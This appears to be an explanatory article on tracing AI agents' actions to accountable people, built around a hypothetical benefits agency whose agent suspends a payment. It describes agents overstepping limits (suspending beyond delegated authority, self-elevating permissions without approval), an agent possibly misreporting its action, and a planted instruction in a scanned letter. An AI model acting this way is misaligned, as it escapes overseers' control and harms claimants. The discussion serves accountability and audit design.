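# Tracing AI actions to accountable people and organisations, and what audit evidence is enough for high-stakes use

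## What it means to trace an AI system's action to a principal

Tracing an AI system's action to a principal means using records to identify the person or organisation that permitted the action and the one that must answer for it. The subject has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that take steps in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. An agent chooses many of those steps itself, so the person who set it to work may not know what it did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

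Most of the debate concerns three questions. Should an organisation use a system whose actions nobody can trace when a mistake could deprive someone of income or liberty? How much evidence, and of what quality, is enough to establish what the system did and who was responsible for it? And what do current laws, standards and outside audits require?

### A suspended payment

Suppose a benefits agency has bought an AI agent to help with its backlog. On Monday a caseworker types, "Review the overdue files in my queue and deal with any that lack documents." The agent sorts the files and passes those without proof of income to a second agent that checks documents. The second agent finds no recent payslip in one claimant's file and sends the agency's payment system a request to suspend her payment. The payment system accepts the request because it comes from an account with permission to make such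 changes. The claimant's money does not arrive on Friday, and she finds a lawyer.

The lawyer will want to know:

- What exactly did the system do to the payment, and when?
- On whose authority did it act?
- What limits applied to that authority, and did the suspension fall within them?
- Who must now explain the suspension and put it right?
- What would prove any of these answers?

Surapani and colleagues propose a similar list for every request an agent makes: whose authority it exercises, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which system, under what constraints and with what evidence. The list omits who must answer for the action afterwards, which is probably what the claimant cares about most.

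The example goes further than some agencies plan to. Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services is proposing an AI pilot for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, but the software would only pick out cases for a person to review and would not determine eligibility, according to TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026). Other officials are more willing to go further, or see less choice. In June 2026, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration said agentic AI was ready for mission use as long as agencies pair it with governance and continuous testing, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. The headline of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, sums up the view of an IT official at the US Agriculture Department.

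The suspension was a tool call, a single request by which an agent makes another program do something. The language model inside an agent cannot operate a payment system directly. The software around the model gives it descriptions of the available tools, the model generates a structured request, and a host program executes that request and returns the result, which can influence the model's next step. The payment system therefore received an ordinary request from an ordinary account. Surapani and colleagues also count requests that only read data as tool calls. Those matter to the lawyer too, because the second agent read the claimant's file before it sent the suspension, and misreading that file would explain a wrongful suspension.

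The caseworker and the payment system are linked by a delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from a person through one or more agents to the program that carries out the action. According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-built system can only narrow as it passes down the chain. It may not have done so here. If the agency's caseworkers may recommend a suspension but only a supervisor may order one, then the second agent held a power that the caseworker did not have and could not grant, and the payment system's acceptance of the request does not make the suspension authorised. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for signed records of delegation, describes how the problem worsens as the chain gets longer, because each handover takes the final action further from the original human authorisation and the last agent has no standard way to check that a human authorised what it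 is about to do.

The lawyer will first ask for the log, the record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. Suppose the payment system's log gives a time, an account name and the word "suspended". That record shows what happened and almost nothing else. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in general form. Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, and the log records Agent B's request to an outside service but not that Agent A started the work. The benefits agency has a log but lacks traceability, the ability to follow an action back through records to the principals behind it.

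All this matters more because the agents stopped a benefit, which can leave a household without money for rent. That is high-stakes use, in which a wrong action can seriously harm someone's life, liberty, health, livelihood or rights, or cause damage on a large scale. Had the agents only put the caseworker's queue in order, a mistake would have wasted some of her time. Flagging cases for human review, as Washington proposes, falls somewhere between the two, but it can still do harm. Since about 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used software to score new requests for advance payments of Universal Credit for fraud risk, and has sent those above a threshold to staff. Staff review each flagged case, but the software determines who comes under suspicion. According to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, the department's own fairness analyses point to statistically significant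 disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status.

### The parties who can be principals

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". This definition assumes that whoever holds a permission also answers for its use, which is reasonable when each account belongs to one person. In the benefits agency, the second agent's account holds the permission to suspend payments, but the agent cannot answer for anything because it has no job to lose and no money to compensate the claimant.

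The authorising principal is the person or organisation whose permission an action depends on. The accountable principal is the person or organisation that must explain the action and bear its consequences. One party may fill both roles. In the example, at least four parties have some claim to be called a principal.

The caseworker is the nearest authorising principal, because her instruction started the work. How much she authorised is debatable, since "deal with" could mean writing to the claimant or stopping the claimant's payments.

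The agency authorised the action in a more general way. It chose the agent, set the policies, issued the accounts and holds the legal power to suspend benefits, which makes it the natural candidate for accountable principal. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already ties a computer's decision to a human being by letting a computer make a benefit decision if it is one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Under a provision of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, listed in a Services Australia manual, the Secretary of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. *Counsel* reads the British section as presuming human responsibility, and notes that it dates from long before large language models. The section's word "operation" fits a single machine running fixed rules better than it fits two agents, one of which hands work to the other.

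The software supplier configured the agents and connected them to the payment system, perhaps with broader permissions than the agency realised. These choices can make it accountable to the agency under a contract, even if it owes the claimant nothing directly. Its responsibility can go further under British law. If a company providing services to the government is allowed to make a decision itself, the 1998 Act lets the company's computer make it, and the company is then the responsible person.

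The developer of the underlying model is a principal in yet another sense: a party that the model is meant to serve. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of "principals" whose needs the model should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users. If the benefits agent ran on such a model, the developer's training would have helped shape how the agent interpreted "deal with". But the developer very likely doesn't know of this claimant, and it gave nobody permission to stop her payment.

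The claimant does not fit well into any of these schemes. Surapani and colleagues place "human users or data subjects" together at the top of their hierarchy, as the source of legitimate authority, and want the person who delegated an action to always be able to challenge it. In a public agency, however, the claimant challenges actions that the caseworker delegated. A record designed for the caseworker to check what her agents did may be of no use to a claimant who has no right to see it.

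An Australian case, which involved ordinary automation and no AI agents, shows that an organisation can be accountable for an action that no person authorised. The news agency AAP reported that automated processes ended the income support of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, although legislation passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider each person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, found the cancellations unlawful, according to a summary by Austaxpolicy. DEWR, the employment department that shared responsibility for the scheme, accepted all the recommendations in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The accountable bodies were easy to identify, but the cancellations lacked the human decisions the law required.

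Agents can create the opposite problem, where an action has several plausible authorisers and there is no settled way to choose among them. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for identifying agents, says that determining which human principal is responsible when one agent delegates to another is an unsolved problem. The study points out that assessing the first agent and giving it credentials does not constrain the second.

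### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues separate three words that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

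Any of these can be present without the others. The benefits agency might keep excellent records that nobody examines until the lawyer writes, so its system would be auditable but unaudited. Or an auditor might spend a month on a system that never recorded approvals and still be unable to determine whether a supervisor had approved the suspension. Cases like the second underlie the central claim of *Auditable Agents*, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Its framework divides an audit's verdict into five parts, each needing its own evidence.

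The claim is convincing if accountability means finding out what happened, but less so in the everyday sense of having to bear the consequences. A tribunal might order the agency to restore the payment because the agency cannot show that the suspension was lawful. The agency would then bear the consequences of an action that nobody can reconstruct. The claimant would have her money but no explanation, and the agency would not know whether to retrain the caseworker or call the supplier.

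The framework also lets an auditor name a "responsible component" in the verdict, such as a faulty document-checking tool. An engineer can use that answer, but the lawyer needs to know which person or organisation answers for the tool. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any single deployed system, so the distinction currently rests more on argument than on experience of auditing agents.

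*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes traceable systems from auditable ones. In a traceable system, it is possible to reconstruct who started the work, what permissions that person had at the time, which agent delegated to which, what data each agent used, and how the agents combined their results. An auditable system must also let an independent reviewer judge from that trace alone whether the chain was valid, without running the work again or consulting the current list of permissions. If the caseworker has changed jobs since Monday, a lawyer who checks the current list will get the wrong answer about what the caseworker could authorise that day.

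### Who permitted an action and why it happened

Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for what a system did. A system can have either explainability or traceability without the other, as two variations on the example show.

In one variation, the agency's records show the lawyer whom to write to. They trace the suspension from the payment system through both agents to the caseworker's instruction, and they include the rule that allowed the caseworker to delegate suspensions. But the second agent received forty files without a payslip and suspended only this claimant, and nobody can establish why. Nirupam Samanta observes in an article for ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, that agents often give no human-readable reasoning unless someone has programmed them to log it.

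In the other variation, the log gives a clear reason, "Suspended: proof of income 74 days overdue," but the account listed beside it is one that every agent in the agency shares, and no record connects the job to a person. Samanta describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent assigned to improve a system's performance raises its own permissions for thirty minutes. Auditors find no ticket or human approval, only the line "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." Because such an entry gives a purpose, a hurried reviewer may mistake it for an authorisation and not notice that nobody approved the action.

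If a log entry reads only "the agent decided X", a reader can't tell whether the decision was delegated to the agent or the agent took it on its own. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, tries to prevent this confusion by recording in separate fields the person who began the chain, the agent that selected the action, the agent that sent the request and the tool that received it.

The difference affects what the claimant can argue. *Counsel* explains that benefits regulations in Britain entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. The unexplained suspension can therefore be challenged for inadequate reasons, even though everyone knows who authorised it. Too little human oversight of an automated system may also amount to an unlawful delegation of authority. The claimant could make that argument against the suspension involving the shared account,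 and citing the missing payslip would not rebut it.

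## How an action is linked to the person who authorised it

The lawyer in the benefits example starts with the account name that the payment system recorded beside the suspension. The lawyer may be able to trace that name to a person, depending on how the agency let its agents sign in. The caseworker gave an instruction to a sorting agent, which passed some files to a document agent. The document agent then sent the request that stopped the payment.

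### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The quickest way to connect an agent to a payment system is to give it an existing login. If the document agent uses the caseworker's login, the log lists her name beside the suspension, as it would if she had stopped the payment herself. She may say she was at lunch, but nothing in the log would show whether that is true. The ambiguity can also protect her, because if she did stop the payment by hand, she can blame the agent.

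The other shortcut is the shared account described earlier, usually a service account, which belongs to software rather than an employee. The lawyer can at least see from it that a program stopped the payment.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within a defined context, and a system that receives A's requests cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, A keeps its own identity and acts openly as B's representative. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation because agents' actions are now often indistinguishable from their users'.

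Organisations commonly run AI agents under shared accounts or a human user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed organisations on behalf of Aembit, a company that sells identity software. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43% of them relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity. According to the association's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity. Security Point Break reports the same figure for organisations that cannot do so "very clearly", which would include those that can usually tell the two apart.

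### A credential that names the person and the agent

OAuth is a widely used framework in which a central authorisation server issues tokens, small pieces of data that let one program use another within set limits. RFC 8693 adds a way to trade one token for another. In the benefits agency, an exchange that produces a delegated credential would run as follows:

1. The caseworker signs in, and the agency's authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
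2. An agent that needs to reach another system sends the server two tokens: a "subject token" for the person it represents and an "actor token" for itself.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the agency's policy on whether this agent may act for this caseworker.
4. If the policy allows it, the server issues a new token that identifies both of them.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the receiving system checks it and can copy its contents into the log.

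Suppose the sorting agent has already made one such exchange, and the document agent now makes another with the token it received. The result might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.agency.example",
  "exp": 1791196200,
  "sub": "caseworker-418",
  "scope": "claims.read suspension.recommend",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sorting-agent" }
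  }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, here the agency's own login server.
- `aud` is the audience, the system at which the agent may use the token.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which works out here at 10.30 UTC on Monday 5 October 2026.
- `sub` is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using.
- `scope` lists what the token permits. This one lets the holder read claims and recommend a suspension.
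- `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent now making the request. The `act` nested inside it identifies the agent before that, and in a longer chain the earliest agent sits deepest.

If the payment system logs this token, the lawyer can see that the document agent sent the request on behalf of caseworker 418, after the sorting agent had handled the job. She can also see that the token authorised only a recommendation, not a suspension. She can then ask whether the payment system did not enforce that limit or relied on another permission.

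The standard makes much of this optional. An agent may leave out the actor token, which leaves the server with nothing to identify the agent by. Jones and colleagues use such a request as their example of impersonation. Even when an agent supplies both tokens, the server can still issue a token that doesn't name both parties. An agency can therefore follow RFC 8693 and still have log entries that name only the caseworker.

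The standard requires the receiving system to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", and their nested entries are there to give an investigator a history. The payment system could refuse the document agent, but it should not refuse a request because the sorting agent once handled it.

That history of earlier actors may also be unreliable. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft that would make the use of `act` more consistent, points out that a server that reissues a token can carry earlier actors' names forward without authenticating those actors itself. If a supplier's server wrote "sorting-agent" into a token and the agency's server copied it, the agency's signature on the new token proves only that its server passed the name along. The draft would also label each party as a person,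 a service or an AI agent. The `sub` field can currently identify any of these, and an identifier such as "418" doesn't show which. Some systems don't use `act` and instead infer the agent from the software's registration with the login server, which fails when one registration covers several agents.

### How authority should narrow

A token that names everyone in the chain does not by itself keep an agent within the caseworker's authority. The request should succeed only if the action is one that the caseworker may take, that she lets the sorting agent take, and that the document agent may take. *SARC* calls its version of this rule authority intersection and uses it to stop agents from gaining power as work passes between them.

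In the example, the caseworker may read claims, write to claimants and recommend suspensions. She lets the sorting agent read and recommend. The document agent's account can read, recommend and suspend. Only reading and recommending are permitted at all three steps, so a system that enforced all three sets of permissions would have turned the suspension into a recommendation for a supervisor. The payment system checked only the document agent's account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something the person it serves had no right to request. Surapani and colleagues argue that tool-using agents bring the problem back because the person who asks, the software that chooses the action and the account that holds the permission are now often separate.

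Token exchange can narrow a token's permissions but does not guarantee it. The standard suggests limiting scope and lifetime to protect against abuse, and leaves the rules to whoever runs the server. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* treats a more basic question as unsettled, namely whether an agent that receives a task should act with the delegating agent's authority, its own, or neither. According to South, the problems that existing standards do not solve include agents creating further agents without a clear mechanism for reducing their scope.

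An agent may be able to keep acting in a person's name after her access is withdrawn. According to Jones and colleagues, a token exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and revoking the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one. If the agency withdraws the caseworker's access at 10.05 because she has moved to another team, the document agent's token may still work until 10.30. At two requests a second, the agent could make 3,000 requests in her name in those 25 minutes. The number of possible unauthorised requests grows in proportion to the agent's speed and the token's remaining life. *Authorization Propagation* cites a proof by Parakhin that limiting the number of operations prevents this growth. A token limited to ten operations allows at most ten unauthorised ones, however fast the agent runs.

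None of these limits establishes what the caseworker meant by "deal with". A scope such as `suspension.recommend` describes a type of action, but her instruction was about particular files. South observes that users of ordinary software express their intent clearly and auditably by clicking a button or submitting a form, whereas an agent has to infer how much authority it has from loose language, documents or even a recording. An agency could therefore show that the document agent held a valid token from the caseworker and still be unable to show that she wanted any payment changed.

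The instruction the agent acted on may not have come from the caseworker. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where the content that influenced an action came from. If a scanned letter in the claimant's file contained the words "suspend this claim immediately", and the document agent took them for an instruction, the delegation chain would still run back to the caseworker. The chain would correctly show whose authority the agent used, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it to find out who wanted the claim suspended.

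### Valid identities at every step and no chain

Even when every system on the route checks and approves an identity, the link back to the human task can be lost. Suppose the sorting agent signs in to the document agent's service under its own name. The document agent then signs in under its own name to a connector, a program that translates its requests for the payment system. The connector signs in to the payment system with an API key (a long password for software) that the supplier installed two years ago. Nobody has stolen or forged anything, but the sorting agent's request left out the caseworker's name and the connector's request left out the document agent's name, so the payment system logs a valid request from "connector-prod".

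The connector is a weak point in many current systems. The Model Context Protocol, the connection standard mentioned earlier, places a server between the agent and the final tool. Its initial design had no authentication. According to South, by October 2025 its developers had settled on OAuth for the step between agent and server, but had not fully standardised how the server identifies itself to the tool on the agent's behalf. Many developers wrote their own solutions, so whether the caseworker's identity reaches the payment system depends on who built the connector.

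Actions are even harder to attribute when an agent works for several people. The token above has one `sub` field, which names one person. If the sorting agent combines overdue files from two caseworkers into one batch, it must split the batch again or attribute some suspensions to the wrong caseworker. South says no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group whose members have different permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge, so the "chain" may be a network. *SARC* would record the delegation as a tree of traces that keeps the attribution at each branch.

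### A proposed common audit trail

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that everyone involved in a job keep records that an auditor can later combine. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including RFC 8693. In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. She can't tell which of the three was at fault, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

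Their architecture has four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The caseworker tells the sorting agent to "deal with" the overdue files |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, its scope and its limits | The sorting agent passes on the files and lets the document agent recommend suspensions until 10.30 |
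| Action | A request at the point where it takes effect | The payment system receives the request and stops the payment |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permission, such as an approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | A supervisor approves the case, and the permission changes from "recommend" to "suspend" |

All the records for a job carry the same trace identifier, and each also points to the event before it. The lawyer's expert could follow these pointers back from the suspension to the delegation, and then to the caseworker's typed instruction. Reading the authorisation-transition records in order would show what the document agent was permitted to do when it acted. If the agent never had permission to do more than "recommend", the agency has to explain how the payment stopped.

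The action record is valuable because the agent does not write it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want tools and services to record each request as they observe it at their own boundary, not as the agent reports it. If an agent wrongly reported that it had only recommended a suspension, the payment system's record would contradict that report. The draft is not fully consistent about who creates the record, because its overview assigns action records to the agent while its later definitions place them at the service's boundary.

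Delegation records do not have the same protection. When the sorting agent hands work to the document agent, no outside service needs to observe the handover, and the draft's own sample record is one produced when an agent assigns authority to a sub-agent. The link the lawyer most needs may therefore rest on a record made by the software under investigation. The draft proposes an auditing service independent of the agent, and measures against later alteration, to try to reduce this dependence. It acknowledges that the architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or with an operator who controls every role and colludes across them.

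The trail creates privacy risks. An identifier that lets an auditor follow one job across several services also lets others follow the person behind it, and the records may contain everything the caseworker typed about a claimant. The draft suggests encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. It also suggests keeping the text with the organisation and putting a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, in shared logs. The auditor can then confirm that the text has not changed, but must still persuade the organisation to produce it.

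The proposal remains far from a standard. The May 2026 version was titled *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, but the revision of 7 September drops "AI" and presents the design as a general one for delegated work. The revision is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists the record formats and the method for passing identifiers between systems as work still to do. In July the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), which the IETF's page lists as a step towards forming a working group. In response to a mailing-list request for comments on the proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a home-made session token instead of OAuth. The connector in the benefits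 agency is such a step.

### Signed mandates for payments

Commercial payments raise the same difficulty. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that ordinary logs may contain an entry such as "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user wanted or approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a shopper has authorised. A shopper who is present for the purchase signs a mandate for a specific basket and price. If the agent is to buy later, the shopper signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent must find an offer that meets them.

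A mandate ties the person to the terms of the action more closely than an OAuth scope does. If the caseworker had signed "recommend suspension where proof of income is more than 60 days overdue, for no more than ten claims", nobody would need to argue over what "deal with" meant. But she would have to write those terms, or at least read them. South warns that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of authorisation requests and start to approve them by reflex. A signature given by reflex still proves that someone used her key to approve the terms. It also gives the agency a stronger case against her than the vague instruction did, even if she understood no more of what she was approving.

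### How often the chain exists

The most direct figure comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions back to a human sponsor across all environments, according to Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026*. A news account, *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, instead reports that 28% could reliably trace agents to "an initiating system or human". The difference matters to the lawyer because a trace that ends at the sorting agent has reached an initiating system but not a person.

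The "human sponsor" may not be the person she needs to identify, because in identity management a sponsor is often the employee who looks after an agent's account. The agency might trace every suspension to the IT manager who registered the document agent and still not know which caseworker's instruction led to each one. If "sponsor" is meant that way, fewer than 28% could answer her question. The phrase "across all environments" has the opposite effect on the figure, because an agency with complete records for its payment system but poor ones for its test systems would have to answer no.

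The survey's other results make the low figure plausible. Strata Identity reports that 44% of respondents authenticated agents with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords and 35% with shared service accounts, while only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their active agents. An organisation that cannot list its agents will struggle to identify who set one of them to work. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), announcing the same survey, adds that 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls. The survey relies on self-assessment, and its sponsor benefits commercially from poor results, but Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 89 sources. They find few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated and contest it afterwards.

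### Reconstructing a missing link

If no record links an action to the person who authorised it, an investigator can try to reconstruct the link from the evidence that remains. Nian and colleagues report partly recovering information about responsibility in controlled experiments where the conventional logs were missing. They caution that an investigator can combine evidence that survives in different systems but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

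In the benefits agency, the surviving evidence might include the time of the suspension in the payment system, the caseworker's sign-in that morning, and a note in the claimant's file worded like the document agent's other notes. Together, these could support the conclusion that the document agent probably wrote the request. The lawyer could also use them to identify which supplier to question and which machine to preserve before someone wipes it.

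How far a "probable" attribution can be relied on depends on the method's error rate and the number of candidates. With five agents, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so a method that is right 30% of the time adds little. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If a method identifies the correct party 80% of the time at each step, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, it will reconstruct a three-step chain correctly about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is too unreliable to justify disciplining a caseworker.

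A better method would reduce those errors, but it would still show only that the document agent, a piece of software, wrote the request. It could not show that a caseworker asked for the suspension or that a supervisor approved it, because people give approval outside the text that agents produce. If the agency never recorded an approval, an investigator can report only that none has been found.

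## Who should answer for the action

If the agency's records are complete, the lawyer can trace the suspended payment back through both agents to caseworker 418, whose instruction started the work. But the caseworker did not choose the agents or give the document agent's account the power to suspend payments, and she cannot restore a payment herself. Deciding who must answer for the result therefore requires both a record of who authorised the task and a judgement about who owes the claimant an explanation and a remedy.

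### Accountability to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual official or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, journalist, court or audit office.

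Being held to account differs from supplying information because it can lead to consequences. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The Ombudsman in the Australian case described earlier was a forum in this sense.

The forum need not be one of the actor's principals. In parliamentary politics it usually is, because voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. But a court can judge an agency, and a claimant can bring the agency before a tribunal, even though neither delegated anything to it. A delegation chain lists only those who passed authority down, so it leaves out the people most likely to demand an explanation.

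Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. If the agency published its agents' logs on a website, it would be more transparent, but no particular body would have the job of questioning it about them.

### Four ways to avoid answering

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. An agency could use all four in its reply to the claimant's lawyer.

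It might begin by pointing out that many people worked on the system. The fault could lie in the scanned payslip, the supplier's instructions to the model, the connector's password or the agency's own policy. The supplier probably built on another company's general-purpose model, which many people also worked on. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through such layers a technical problem that engineers can address, but the claimant needs her rent money before that work is finished.

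Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use when many people have contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the most senior official, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by their own actions. The claimant needs only the first, because a tribunal can order the agency to restore her payment without deciding which employee was at fault. Judging each person separately is fairer when the agency is considering discipline, and it matters greatly only in that case whether the log distinguishes the caseworker from the IT manager.

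The reply might also be that the error is a bug, which any software can have. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because even a good model makes some mistakes. If the supplier promised 98% accuracy in reading payslips, the agency should expect about 100 misreadings in 5,000 files, and the claimant's may be one of them. But people decided that 98% was good enough, and that a misreading could stop a payment before anyone checked it. Cooper and colleagues describe how a company can alternate between two excuses. If someone complains about a single decision, the company points to an overall error rate within the promised margin. If that fails, it calls the decision a bug.

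The letter might blame the computer by saying "The system suspended your payment." Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet caused the injury, but it intended nothing and cannot answer for it. Cooper and colleagues add a modern reversal, in which a company blames the user for misusing a system whose interface or intended use the company left unclear. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which blame shifted to drivers. In the benefits agency, the equivalent would be to say that the caseworker should have typed a clearer instruction than "deal with".

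Finally, the supplier may own the software and accept no liability for what it does. Its contract might exclude compensation for wrongful suspensions, and it might cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. The agency would then have to answer for software that it cannot inspect. This is hard on the agency, but unlike the claimant, it agreed to the contract.

### The responsibility gap

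It is possible that nobody was careless. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines nobody can then justly take responsibility for the harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible only if she had enough control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
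3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore neither has enough control over some of the machine's actions for us to hold them responsible justly.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

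The third premise doesn't quite describe the benefits agents, because a language model usually does not retrain itself while a caseworker uses it. But neither the supplier nor the agency could have listed every way the agents might interpret "deal with", so no manual could have given the caseworker the control that the second premise assumes.

Matthias's argument is weaker when applied to the decision to use the machine than to a single action. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly disclose the dangers. Similarly, the agency could not have predicted this suspension, but it could have predicted that an AI agent with the power to stop payments would sometimes stop the wrong one. Matthias also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although someone can owe compensation without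 deserving blame. Cooper and colleagues separate the two and, for a range of harms with many contributors, favour strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault.

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or that it matters much. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a process flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. For example, people could come to expect whoever deploys an agent to explain its mistakes. This is plausible over a decade, but it gives little help to a claimant whose payment stops before that expectation has formed.

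In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) argue that the dispute is partly about what "responsibility" means. They propose treating it as a problem of conceptual engineering, or working out what a concept ought to mean. The benefits case supports them, because there may be a gap if responsibility means deserving blame, but there is none if it means owing the claimant an explanation and her money, since the agency owes her both.

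Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines may create responsibility gaps, but he says these need not be a problem and asks those who worry about them to show what harm they would do. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This argument is about what the words mean, and Königs could accept it and still ask what the claimant has lost once she has her money back. One answer is that if nobody is to blame, nobody may feel pressure to change the system, and it will stop someone else's payment. A forum can create that pressure by imposing consequences on the agency, whether or not it finds anyone to blame.

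In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, handing the choice to a machine may spare people a heavy burden. Choosing which of two families gets the last emergency payment might be such a case, but stopping a payment over a missing payslip is not.

### Tracing an action to someone who understands

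Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use the word "tracing" differently from engineers. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets out two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that acts without constant direction. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for its effects.

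An engineer uses logs to trace the suspension back to a name. The philosophical condition concerns what that person understood and accepted beforehand. The agency could trace the suspension to someone who doesn't meet this condition. Its logs lead to caseworker 418, but she may have thought that the agents could only recommend suspensions. Conversely, a manager may have studied the agents thoroughly and accepted responsibility for them, while the payment log shows only "connector-prod".

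The two kinds of tracing need different evidence. To show that someone met the philosophical condition, the agency would need documents from before the suspension, such as the test results the manager read, a list of the agents' powers and a signed acceptance of the role. Even these would not show that the manager could switch the agents off, or that the agency could afford to compensate anyone.

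### Four hundred approvals a day

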